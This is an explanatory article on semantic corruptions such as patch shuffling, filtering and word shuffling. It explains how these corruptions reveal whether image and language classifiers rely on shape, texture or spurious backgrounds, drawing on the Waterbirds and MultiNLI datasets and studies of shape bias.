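# Input corruptions that remove shape or word meaning, and what they show about classifiers

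## What these corruptions are for

An image classifier assigns a label to a photograph, and a text classifier assigns one to a sentence or a pair of sentences. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test inputs that resemble its training inputs, but accuracy doesn't show what in the input the classifier relied on. Semantic corruptions are simple operations used to investigate this. One cuts a picture into squares and shuffles them, another deletes some of the picture's coarse or fine detail, and another puts the words of a sentence in random order. Each destroys much of what gives the input its meaning (the shape of an object, the sense of a sentence) but keeps simpler properties such as colour or word counts. If a classifier still predicts the label better than chance, it must be using something that survived the corruption.

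Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, shows why this is needed. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

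A program that used only the background would be right on 95% of pictures mixed in this way. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the usual way. Its average accuracy on test images, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. The network used the birds to some extent, since a rule based only on the background would get every mismatched picture wrong. But it also relied on the background a good deal, which the 97.3% average alone could not show.

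Sagawa and colleagues could see the problem because they had pasted the pictures together themselves and knew the background of each. Most datasets don't record this, but corrupting the images is another way to detect the problem. If a corruption destroys the bird's shape and keeps the rest of the image, any accuracy above chance comes from what is left.

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, did this by cutting images 224 pixels on a side into small squares and shuffling them. Shuffling breaks up wings and webbed feet but leaves water recognizable. They first built a version of the data in which the background was unrelated to the label. On that version, a classifier trained and tested on whole images reached 86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on images shuffled in squares of 14 and 7 pixels reached 58% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%, so very little of the bird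 was left. On the original, skewed data, classifiers trained on equally finely shuffled images still reached at least 85%, and most of their accuracy above 50% must have come from the background.

How far that 85% exceeds guessing depends on the mix of labels. If 56 images are 5% of the waterbirds, the training set of Sagawa and colleagues holds about 1,120 waterbirds, and always answering "landbird" would be right for roughly 77% of the images. Puli and colleagues also used a subsample with equal numbers of both labels, where always answering "landbird" would be right 50% of the time. They do not specify which mix the 85% comes from, so the margin over guessing is either 35 points or about 8.

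For the same reason, any Waterbirds result should be reported with the version of the dataset used. In the balanced subsample, 90% of birds match their background in training and the relation reverses in the test set, where an ordinarily trained classifier scores 68.0%. The original labels also contain mistakes, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes separate results for a "Corrected Waterbirds". Researchers still use the dataset to compare methods that reduce classifiers' reliance on the background, as in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025).

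### Semantic features, nuisances and low-level statistics

A *semantic feature* has the same relation to the label wherever the data come from, as the shape of a cow's head does when the task is to recognise cows. A *nuisance* is a feature whose relation to the label changes between settings. The background is a nuisance in animal photographs, because those taken in natural habitats mostly show cows on grass and penguins on snow, while those taken elsewhere may not. For a classifier that looks for an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, the heart's outline is semantic. The way a particular hospital's scanner renders the air in the lungs is a nuisance, because one hospital may contribute more sick patients than another.

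Within a single dataset, a nuisance may predict the label better than anything else does, which is why classifiers pick it up. Whether a feature is a nuisance depends on the task. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the water would be semantic and the bird would be the nuisance.

*Low-level statistics* are properties that a program can compute without recognising anything. For images, these include the colour histogram (how many pixels have each colour), local texture, and the power spectrum (how much of the image consists of coarse patterns and how much of fine ones). For text, the main example is word counts.

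"Low-level" and "nuisance" are different properties, and much of the difficulty in reading these tests comes from treating them as the same. The corruptions act on the first property. Shuffling the squares of an image preserves features that fit inside one square and destroys those that span several, regardless of what the label depends on. Puli and colleagues give examples of a semantic feature that survives and a nuisance that doesn't. A small beak is semantic, but it survives because it fits inside a square. A dog that often appears in photographs of cows is a nuisance, but the shuffle destroys its shape along with the cow's. Whoever runs the test therefore has to know, or assume, which parts of the input carry the meaning.

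### A formal definition

Puli and colleagues define the ideal case exactly. They consider a whole family of settings (different places, hospitals or years) that differ only in how often each nuisance accompanies each label. A transformation T is a semantic corruption if, in every one of these settings,

T(x, δ) ⫫ x∗ | z

The symbols mean the following.

- x is the input, say a photograph of a bird. It has a label y, which the formula leaves out.
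- x∗ stands for the semantic features, here the bird itself. Puli and colleagues assume that the photograph determines x∗, but not that anyone knows how to compute it.
- z is the nuisance, here the background.
- δ is the randomness in the corruption, such as the order in which the squares end up. It has no connection with the picture or the label.
- ⫫ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given".

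This means that once the background z is known, the corrupted picture gives no further information about the bird. Conditioning on z is essential because waterbirds mostly appear over water, so a shuffled picture full of water still gives information about the bird. Requiring T(x, δ) and x∗ to be independent without conditioning on z would rule out every corruption that keeps the background, even though keeping the background is the goal.

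A short derivation connects the definition to accuracy. Write T for the corrupted picture and average over all the birds that might have been in it:

p(y | T, z) = ∫ p(y | x∗, T, z) p(x∗ | T, z) dx∗ = ∫ p(y | x∗, z) p(x∗ | z) dx∗ = p(y | z)

T drops out of the first factor because the bird and background together contain all the information in the photograph about the label, and it drops out of the second by the definition. So a classifier that sees only the corrupted picture can do no better than one that knows the background. If the background is unrelated to the label, the classifier can do no better than chance. The 57% and 58% on finely shuffled birds therefore suggest that a little information about the bird survives the shuffling, and that patch shuffling is only approximately a semantic corruption.

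Puli and colleagues also construct a toy case in which shuffling meets the definition exactly. Each input is a list of three numbers, two equal to z and one equal to −z, and the label is the position of −z. With z = 2, label 1 gives (−2, 2, 2) and label 2 gives (2, −2, 2). Shuffling puts one −2 and two 2s in random order whatever the label was, which removes the semantic feature. It preserves z, because the three numbers add up to z in any order. If z tends to be higher for some labels than for others, a classifier can still use z to predict the label after the shuffle.

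### Two ways to fail

A corruption can meet the definition and still be useless. Replacing every pixel with random noise removes all information about the bird, as required, but it also removes all information about the background. Any classifier then falls to chance, even one that relied entirely on the background, so the tester can't tell what the classifier was using.

At the other extreme, T returns the picture unchanged. A high score could then come from either the bird or the background, so the tester still can't tell which one the classifier uses.

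A useful corruption must therefore also preserve all the information the nuisance provides about the label. Puli and colleagues write this as y ⫫ z | T(x, δ), meaning that once the corrupted picture is known, also knowing the background doesn't help predict the label. When both properties hold, predicting the label from the corrupted picture is equivalent to predicting it from the nuisance, and methods that use one classifier to correct another rely on this equivalence.

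Without a record of the nuisance, though, we can't measure how closely a given corruption approximates it, so the choice of corruption has to rest on knowledge of the task. For birds, the ideal corruption would erase exactly the bird and fill the hole with plausible background, but someone would have to outline the bird in every image. Shuffling and filtering are substitutes that need no outlines, but they risk removing too little or too much.

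### The same problem in text

For language, the usual task is natural language inference. The classifier receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and labels how the hypothesis relates to the premise. If the premise is "Alice sat while Bob stood," the hypothesis "Alice sat" follows from it, so the label is *entailment*. "Bob sat" conflicts with it, so the label is *contradiction*. "Alice was tired" might or might not be true, so the label is *neutral*.

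It is unclear what one would outline in a sentence, because the meaning depends on word order and is not contained in a subset of the words. Puli and colleagues give the premise "Jon speaks but Bob does not", which entails "Jon speaks". The same words can be reordered as "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which contradicts "Jon speaks". A classifier that sees the words in random order cannot distinguish the two premises.

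A classifier given shuffled sentences can still use word counts, which are informative in this task. The people who wrote the hypotheses for the standard datasets tended to produce contradictions by inserting *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. Sagawa and colleagues split one such dataset, MultiNLI, into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains one of these four words. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples were entailments with a negation word. They trained BERT, a language network from 2018, on the task, and its accuracy was 82.5% on average across test examples but 65.7% on its worst group. Negation words correlate with contradiction as water backgrounds do with waterbirds, and they remain in the sentence when its words are shuffled.

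### Two tests

In a *fixed-model test*, researchers take a classifier already trained on clean inputs and run it on corrupted ones. The score shows whether that particular classifier can still predict the label from what the corruption leaves intact.

In a *retrained test*, researchers train and test a new classifier on corrupted inputs. The score shows how well that kind of classifier can learn to predict the label from the information the corruption leaves intact.

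The experiment with shuffled birds tested a model that had been retrained on shuffled images. This kind of test provides information about the dataset, while testing a model trained only on normal images provides information about that model. The two results can disagree, because a model may do badly on shuffled images simply because it was never trained on them, even though the background is still there to use.

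Researchers "probe" a classifier by feeding it altered inputs like these and observing its predictions. In the study of neural networks, a "probe" can also be a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. This second method does not involve corrupting the input.

### Where the method comes from

Vision scientists used scrambled pictures long before anyone showed them to a neural network. Malach, Reppas and colleagues (1995), in *Object-related activity revealed by functional magnetic resonance imaging in human occipital cortex*, looked for the parts of the human brain that respond to objects. *Cortical and white matter mapping in the visual system* describes the design as alternating pictures of objects with scrambled versions of the same pictures. The two sets have the same basic properties, so a region that responds more to the intact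 pictures is presumably responding to the object. Brain scientists use the scrambled pictures to subtract the low-level response, whereas people testing a classifier want to know how large that response is.

Later studies varied the amount of scrambling. *The large-scale organization of shape processing in the ventral and dorsal pathways* used photographs of tools and other everyday objects cut into 4, 16, 64 and 256 squares. In *The effect of progressive image scrambling on neuronal responses at three stations*, Clark, Chilcott and Colombo (2022) used up to 1,209 segments and recorded from neurons in pigeons. In one brain region, the neurons responded less as the scrambling increased. Clark and colleagues could not tell whether those neurons were sensitive to the object's shape or just to coarse patterns of light and dark, because scrambling disrupts both.

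So the basic properties are not quite the same. *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* raises a related problem, that the cuts add straight edges the original picture didn't have. *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons* checked for this by laying a grid of lines over intact objects. Its second control was phase scrambling, which keeps the strength of every spatial frequency in the picture but randomises how the frequencies line up. Phase scrambling does not guarantee a meaningless image, though. In *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition*, volunteers who saw faint pictures reported recognising something in 28% of the phase-scrambled ones, compared with 48% of the real ones.

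According to Puli and colleagues, Carlucci and colleagues (2019) used shuffled images to train a network to recover the original arrangement. Qin and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, to respond differently to an image and its shuffled copy, reasoning that only nuisances could make the shuffled copy predictable. Puli and colleagues then grouped shuffling, filtering and the older practice of masking part of the input under the definition above. The text corruptions are now used on language models. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes experiments that delete words, replace them with common function words or scramble their inner letters, at rates from 10% to 100% of the chosen passage.

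## Shuffling image patches

Patch shuffling needs an image and one number, the side p of the squares in pixels. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with p dividing both, the steps are:

1. Cut the image into squares of p × p pixels. This gives K = (H/p) × (W/p) patches. Number them row by row.
2. Draw a random permutation π, which is an order of the numbers 1 to K, with all K! orders equally likely.
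3. Build a new image of the same size with patch π(k) in position k. Do not turn, resize or blend the patches.

Cutting a 224 × 224 pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide (p = 14) gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The tester normally draws a new permutation of the patches for every image.

Every pixel of the original appears exactly once in the result, so the colour histogram, average brightness and overall contrast are identical. Each patch also keeps its contents and orientation, so a patch of feathers or ripples looks the same as before. The shuffle destroys each patch's position in the frame and its relations to other patches, such as which one lay above which and where a contour continued.

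All orders are equally likely, so two images made of the same patches produce the same shuffled images with the same probabilities. A shuffled image therefore contains exactly the information in the unordered collection of patches, and we can judge the corruption by what we can learn about the label from that collection.

Shuffling patches only partly preserves an image's power spectrum. Total power stays the same because it depends only on the pixel values, but shuffling breaks up patterns coarser than a patch, and the new edges between patches add fine detail.

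### What happens to one row of pixels

With p = 14, a row of 224 pixels is cut into 16 runs. The row has 223 pairs of horizontal neighbours. Each run contains 13 of them, so 16 × 13 = 208 pairs stay together, and only the 15 pairs that straddle a cut can be separated. Of the 217 pairs of pixels 7 apart, each run contains 7, so 112 stay together. Pixels 14 or more apart always lie in different patches, so the shuffle preserves none of those pairs except by chance. In general, for a distance d smaller than p, (W/p) × (p − d) of the W − d pairs in a row of W pixels stay together.

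Shuffling patches preserves texture but not outlines, because texture depends on pixels a few steps apart, while the outline of a bird depends on pixels dozens of steps apart.

A few longer relations survive by chance. The 16 × 16 grid has 240 pairs of patches that lie side by side, and a random shuffle leaves on average about 0.9 of them side by side in their original order. Coarse grids need more care because they have few possible orders. A 2 × 2 grid has only 24, so one shuffle in 24 returns the original image.

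### The three-number example

A toy case from Puli and colleagues shows what it takes for shuffling to work perfectly. The label y is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The nuisance z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean D × y and variance 1, where D varies between settings. The input is a list of three numbers, with −z in position y and z in the other two positions.

The label y is 1 if the second and third numbers have the same sign, 2 if the first and third do, and 3 otherwise, so reading it requires comparing numbers at different positions. Shuffling makes that comparison useless but leaves z readable.

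If D = 1, z averages 1, 2 or 3 depending on the label. A classifier given the shuffled list can guess the label whose average is nearest to z and be right about 59% of the time, compared with 33% for blind guessing. If D = 0, z has no relation to the label and accuracy drops to 33%. With the unshuffled list, it can be right every time in both settings.

The example works because the three labels produce the same collection of pieces once z is fixed. This isn't true of photographs. A photograph of a gull has white patches, and perhaps a beak, that one of a landbird on the same beach would not, and shuffling doesn't remove them. How much they reveal about the label depends on the patch size.

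### Choosing the patch size

Patches should be smaller than the features that carry meaning and larger than the nuisance details. The right size depends on how large the object is in the frame. A bird 50 pixels across can fit inside one 56-pixel patch and stay intact, but 14-pixel patches cut it into at least four columns and four rows. If birds vary in size across the dataset, one patch size removes more shape from some pictures than from others.

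Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut images into a 3 × 3 grid to suppress global shape (the outline and arrangement of the whole object) and into a 6 × 6 grid to suppress local shape (the contours of its parts). On 224-pixel images, the patches are about 75 and 37 pixels wide. Other researchers test a range of patch sizes, as Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) did in *The Shape of Events* to find the scale of the cues their networks rely on.

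No patch size helps if the nuisance depends on position. Puli and colleagues describe a dataset of handwritten digits, each in the centre of a frame of coloured squares. The digit usually determines the colour of each square, by a rule that differs between positions in the frame. Shuffling mixes up the positions, so it destroys the nuisance that a tester would want to keep. They did not use shuffling on this dataset.

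Published patch sizes are easy to misread because some researchers give the width of a patch in pixels and others give the number of patches along each side of the image. Shuffling smaller patches destroys more of the shape, so the destruction increases as the pixel width falls or the number of patches rises. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, an 8 × 8 grid has 64 patches that are each 28 pixels wide, while 8-pixel patches make a 28 × 28 grid of 784 patches.

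The phrase "8 × 8 patches" can mean a grid of 64 patches or patches that are 8 pixels on each side. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) describes "a decomposition into 8 × 8 patches" that destroys most of the shape and keeps most of the texture. This probably means a grid of 64. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses 8 × 8 as a size in pixels. Its classifier, which identifies the program that generated an image, dropped from 99.43% accuracy with 32 × 32 patches to 92.49% with 8 × 8. A reader who took these sizes for grids could conclude that finer shuffling made the task easier. A report on shuffled images should therefore give the patch side in pixels together with the image size.

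### Variants

*Patch rotation* rotates each patch in place. Contours no longer meet at the patch borders, but the coarse layout survives, so a blue patch of sky stays at the top. It suits cases where the nuisance depends on position, but it preserves more shape than shuffling does.

*Pixel shuffling* is the extreme case p = 1. It keeps the colours of the individual pixels but removes all texture. It is a useful baseline because if a classifier trained on shuffled patches does better than one trained on shuffled pixels, it is using patterns within the patches.

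*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* proposes *diamond shuffling*, which also keeps every pixel but uses diamond-shaped patches. It uses diamonds because many networks divide images into a square grid themselves. Vision transformers, for example, process each square as a unit. One version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels, uses squares of 14 pixels on a 224-pixel image. Shuffling square patches at p = 14 changes only the order of its units, but cuts through many units of a transformer that uses 16-pixel squares. Comparing the two networks on the same shuffled images would therefore partly measure how well each network's grid matches the shuffling grid, whereas diamond patches match neither network's grid.

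The order can also be random or fixed. With a fixed order, the tester draws one permutation and applies it to every image. This removes no information under the formal definition, because the permutation can be undone and the output still determines the bird. A network trained on such images can learn, for instance, that the top left corner appears in the middle. A fixed order can still confuse a network trained only on normal images, but a test that retrains the network on shuffled images needs a new random order for each image. Drawing a new order each time an image comes up in training is safer, because the network then can't memorise particular shuffled pictures.

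### How much shape survives

Puli and colleagues ran the most direct check at five patch sizes, using the version of Waterbirds in which the background is unrelated to the label. The table shows the accuracy at each size and the share of horizontally adjacent pixel pairs that stay together.

| Patch side (pixels) | Number of patches | Neighbouring pixels kept together | Pixels 14 apart kept together | Accuracy |
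|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 112 | 4 | 99.6% | 93% | 76% |
| 56 | 16 | 98.7% | 80% | 73% |
| 28 | 64 | 97% | 53% | 64% |
| 14 | 256 | 93% | 0% | 58% |
| 7 | 1,024 | 86% | 0% | 57% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier for whole images is 36 points above chance. Accuracy is still 26 points above chance when the image is cut into quarters and shuffled, and 14 points above with 28-pixel patches. Halving the patches from 14 to 7 pixels makes almost no difference. The background does not predict the class in these data, so the accuracy that remains after shuffling quarters is not a sign of reliance on the background.

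The last 7 points could come from small beaks, from plumage colour or from the number of bird-coloured patches, which indicates how large the bird is. Sampling error probably doesn't explain them. If the test set had 800 images, like the other Waterbirds test set that Puli and colleagues used, one standard error would be just under 2 points, so 57% and 58% would both be distinguishable from 50%, though not from each other.

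The classifier's accuracy in this check is a lower bound on the information that survives, because a better classifier might find more. The check also requires a record of the background, so testers usually have to apply the result from a dataset like this one and assume that their own objects fill a similar part of the frame.

Burgert and colleagues measured the images themselves, without any classifier. They shuffled 800 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in a 6 × 6 grid and computed four numbers for each. Two concern texture:

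- *Local variance* is the average variance of brightness within windows of 11 × 11 pixels.
- *High-frequency energy* is the share of the power spectrum that belongs to fine patterns.

They divided each by its value for the original image and capped the result at 1. The other two numbers compare edges in the original with edges at the same place in the altered image:

- *Edge similarity* applies a standard index of structural similarity to maps of the edges.
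- *Gradient correlation* measures how closely changes in brightness agree from pixel to pixel.

Patch shuffling scored 1.000 on both texture measures, 0.205 on edge similarity and 0.147 on gradient correlation, an average of 0.176 for the two edge measures. Patch rotation also scored 1.000 for texture but kept more of the edges, with an average of 0.293. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while preserving strong edges, scored 0.521 for texture and 0.796 for edges.

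These scores show that shuffling acts on the intended property, but they are inexact. The fine-detail score is capped, so 1.000 means "at least as much fine detail as before" and doesn't measure any detail that the cuts add. The edge scores compare the two images place by place, so they would also drop if the whole photograph moved sideways, even though the object's shape would stay the same. A score of 0.176 therefore shows that the edges have moved, but not that the object is unrecognisable.

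People can often still classify shuffled images. In the same study, volunteers saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. They kept about 76% of their accuracy when the images were shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues accept that their transformations reduce shape without eliminating it.

### The artificial edges between patches

Shuffling also adds straight edges to the image where patches meet that were not neighbors in the original photograph. At p = 14, a quarter of all pixels touch such an edge, and at p = 7 nearly half do. A network trained on clean photographs was not trained on this pattern, so its accuracy might drop because of the new edges rather than the missing shape. Vision scientists raised the same objection to the use of scrambled pictures in brain studies.

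Burgert and colleagues tested this by adding the edges without moving the patches. They shuffled an image, copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the patch borders, and pasted them onto the original image. The result is a normal photograph with a grid of mismatched lines across it. The table gives relative accuracy (accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals) for a ResNet-50 with basic training, a ResNet-50 with modern training, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent design.

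| Network | Grid | Lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 2 × 2 | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| | 4 × 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| | 8 × 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 2 × 2 | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| | 4 × 4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| | 8 × 8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 2 × 2 | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| | 4 × 4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| | 8 × 8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The full shuffle does more damage than the lines in all nine comparisons, so Burgert and colleagues are right to conclude that the artificial edges alone do not explain the results. For some networks, though, the edges explain a lot. With the 8 × 8 grid, ConvNeXtV2 loses only 9 points to the lines and 65 to the full shuffle, while the ResNet-50 with modern training loses 45 to the lines and 66 to the full shuffle. With the 4 × 4 grid, the same ResNet-50 loses 13 points to the lines and 16 to the full shuffle.

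These figures probably overstate the effect of the edges. Burgert and colleagues point out that the pasted lines also interrupt the object's real contours, so part of the damage from the lines is to shape. Even so, a drop in accuracy on shuffled images is much better evidence of reliance on shape for ConvNeXtV2 than for either ResNet-50. Without a control like this one, a tester can't tell how strong that evidence is for a given model.

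Kihara and colleagues trained ordinary image networks to imitate one that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so mostly capture edges. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as the shuffled patches got smaller, which the researchers take as direct evidence that the networks depend on shape that extends across patches. But the same networks also did worse than normal ones under heavy pixelation, which adds blocky edges without moving anything. Some of their extra accuracy loss under shuffling may therefore come from the edges that shuffling adds.

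Tests that retrain the network on shuffled images largely avoid the problem. The cuts fall in the same places in every training image, whatever the label, so the network can learn to ignore them.

### Putting the patches back in order

Shuffled patches can still determine the original picture, as jigsaw pieces do. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so the right-hand column of a patch nearly matches the left-hand column of the patch that was to its right. A program can score every pairing by this match and join the patches that fit best. For 256 patches, this takes about 130,000 comparisons, which is little work for a computer. Carlucci and colleagues trained a network to recover the original arrangement, which is the same kind of task.

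Reassembling the image gets harder as the patches get smaller. At p = 112, there are only 24 arrangements, and a program can try them all. At p = 56, there are about 21 trillion, but the program can compare patch borders, each with 168 numbers to match (56 pixels with three colour values each). At p = 7, a border has only 21 numbers and each patch has 1,023 possible neighbours, so many wrong pairings will fit about as well as the right one.

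Large patches therefore hide the shape without erasing it. If only one arrangement of the patches makes a coherent photograph, the shuffled image still determines the bird, so the shuffle fails the formal definition however poorly a particular classifier does on it. Hiding the shape may be enough in a fixed-model test, because a classifier trained on whole photographs hasn't been trained to reassemble them. In a retrained test, the classifier could learn to do so. The 76% and 73% accuracies on balanced Waterbirds at 112 and 56 pixels may come from parts of birds that fit inside a patch or from some reassembly, and the accuracies alone don't show which.

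The same patches can form different pictures, though. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images made from the same 16 patches. In one pair, the patches show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The researchers made the pairs with an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. At each step, the generator estimated what to change for each arrangement, and the program undid the rearrangement and combined the two estimates. The patches gradually came to fit both objects.

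A classifier passes this test only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. One that ignored the order of the patches would give both pictures the same label, so it could never pass. Doshi and colleagues also checked whether the borders between patches were enough to identify the object. They tested BagNets, networks that classify an image using only small regions, some of which span the borders. If the borders were enough, BagNets should have succeeded, but they stayed near chance.

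These pairs exist because the generator fitted the patches to two objects at once. The patches of an ordinary photograph are not fitted this way, and when each is a quarter of the image wide, as in these pairs, usually only one arrangement makes sense.

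## How trained vision models do on shuffled images

Researchers often take networks trained only on ordinary photographs and test them on shuffled ones. The score in this fixed-model test measures the network, not the dataset. Interest in the test comes largely from a dispute over whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by texture.

The dispute began with convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which scan an image with small learned filters and combine the results over many layers. On the usual account, early layers detect edges, middle layers detect parts such as wheels, and late layers detect whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that texture matters more than this account implies.

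### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first removed cues one at a time. People and networks both recognised almost every object in colour and in greyscale. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider on drawings of the edges. But the networks had not been trained on silhouettes or drawings, and that alone might explain their poor results.

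The main experiment therefore used pictures in which shape and texture point to different answers. A technique called style transfer repaints one picture with the surface of another, for example a cat with elephant skin. The set has 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories. Anyone who answers "cat" has followed the shape, and anyone who answers "elephant" has followed the texture. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

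shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all designed between 2012 and 2015, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. There were many of these, because a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

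Whether a model relies more on texture or shape depends on its training data. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset had a shape bias of 81%.

### Classifying from small windows

A network can do well on ImageNet without using global shape at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed this by building a network that can't use it. Their BagNet handles an image as a collection of small overlapping windows, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version:

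1. For each window xᵢ, a modified ResNet-50 computes a list of 2,048 numbers, f(xᵢ).
2. A linear classifier with weights w_c turns the list into a score for each class c.
3. The network averages these scores over all N windows and converts the averages into probabilities.

The score of a class is therefore

score(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ w_c · f(xᵢ)

A model that averages evidence across windows of an image doesn't use the windows' positions, so their order has no effect on the result. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

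Patch shuffling still changes a BagNet's input because some of its windows cross the cuts between patches. If a 224-pixel image is cut into 56-pixel patches, about 59% of all possible 17-pixel windows lie inside one patch and stay intact. With 28-pixel patches only 21% do, and with 14-pixel patches none do. A BagNet's output is therefore nearly independent of patch order only when the patches are much larger than its windows. Any drop in accuracy comes from the new content in windows that cross the cuts, since a BagNet doesn't use the windows' arrangement.

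The next table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses out of 1,000. The figures come from Geirhos and colleagues, who trained and tested each network on ordinary ImageNet and then again on the repainted version.

| Network | Window (pixels) | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |
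| BagNet-33 | 33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Brendel and Bethge themselves reported slightly higher accuracy on ImageNet, 87.6% with 33-pixel windows and 80.5% with 17-pixel windows, which is about equal to AlexNet's. Windows 9 pixels wide gave 70%. The same windows are nearly useless on the repainted images, which means much of the information they carried was texture.

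Some of the features BagNets use in the windows are not part of the object. For example, BagNets often identify a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold the fish up for the camera.

BagNet shows that small windows contain enough information to label most of ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks label images this way. Brendel and Bethge tested whether they do by covering scattered squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect if the squares are further apart than a window. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added up for squares more than 30 pixels apart. They were further from adding up in deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests that these networks combine distant parts of the image in ways that a BagNet cannot.

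### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to the cue-conflict experiment for three reasons. First, what the experiment treated as texture also included other cues, such as colour and pieces of contour. For "bottle", Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles side by side. Second, the texture filled both the object and the background, which favours texture in any network that adds up local evidence. Third, people answered by clicking on category icons, which are outlines and may have prompted them to go by shape.

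Separate evidence supports the complaint about backgrounds. Doshi and colleagues removed the texture outside the object and retested 86 networks. The networks' shape bias rose substantially, about as much as it does after training on stylised images, even though the networks themselves had not changed.

A further objection concerns what the experiment measures. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, and still be unable to do without shape in an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 ImageNet categories, 800 in all, in five versions:

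- the original;
- shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid, to suppress global shape;
- shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid, to suppress local shape;
- smoothed with a bilateral filter, to suppress texture;
- converted to greyscale, to suppress colour.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any given photograph. They chose from written category names, not icons, and could also answer "not clear". The networks classified the same images, and an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table gives relative accuracy for people and seven of the twelve networks.

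| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
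| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ViT and DeiT are vision transformers trained on labelled images. CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match each of 400 million images to its caption.

Every network in the table, like the people, lost the most accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, and 28% when much of the local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They add that better training can reduce the reliance on local shape considerably, since a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when much of the local shape was removed.

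### How well the local-shape account holds up

The comparison between texture and shape is uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' own checks, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A network might therefore lose more accuracy under shuffling just because shuffling removes more. Stronger smoothing would not fix this, because it also starts to remove edges. Shuffling also adds artificial lines along the cuts, which the bilateral filter does not, and these lines account for some of the drop in accuracy.

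Their experiments with two cues suppressed together avoid part of this problem. The experiments used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and then on smaller sets of everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and almost gone when only colour remained. These results support the account better than the single-cue results do, because they show how well the networks classify with each cue alone. However, the "only shape" images were smoothed greyscale photographs that still contained some texture.

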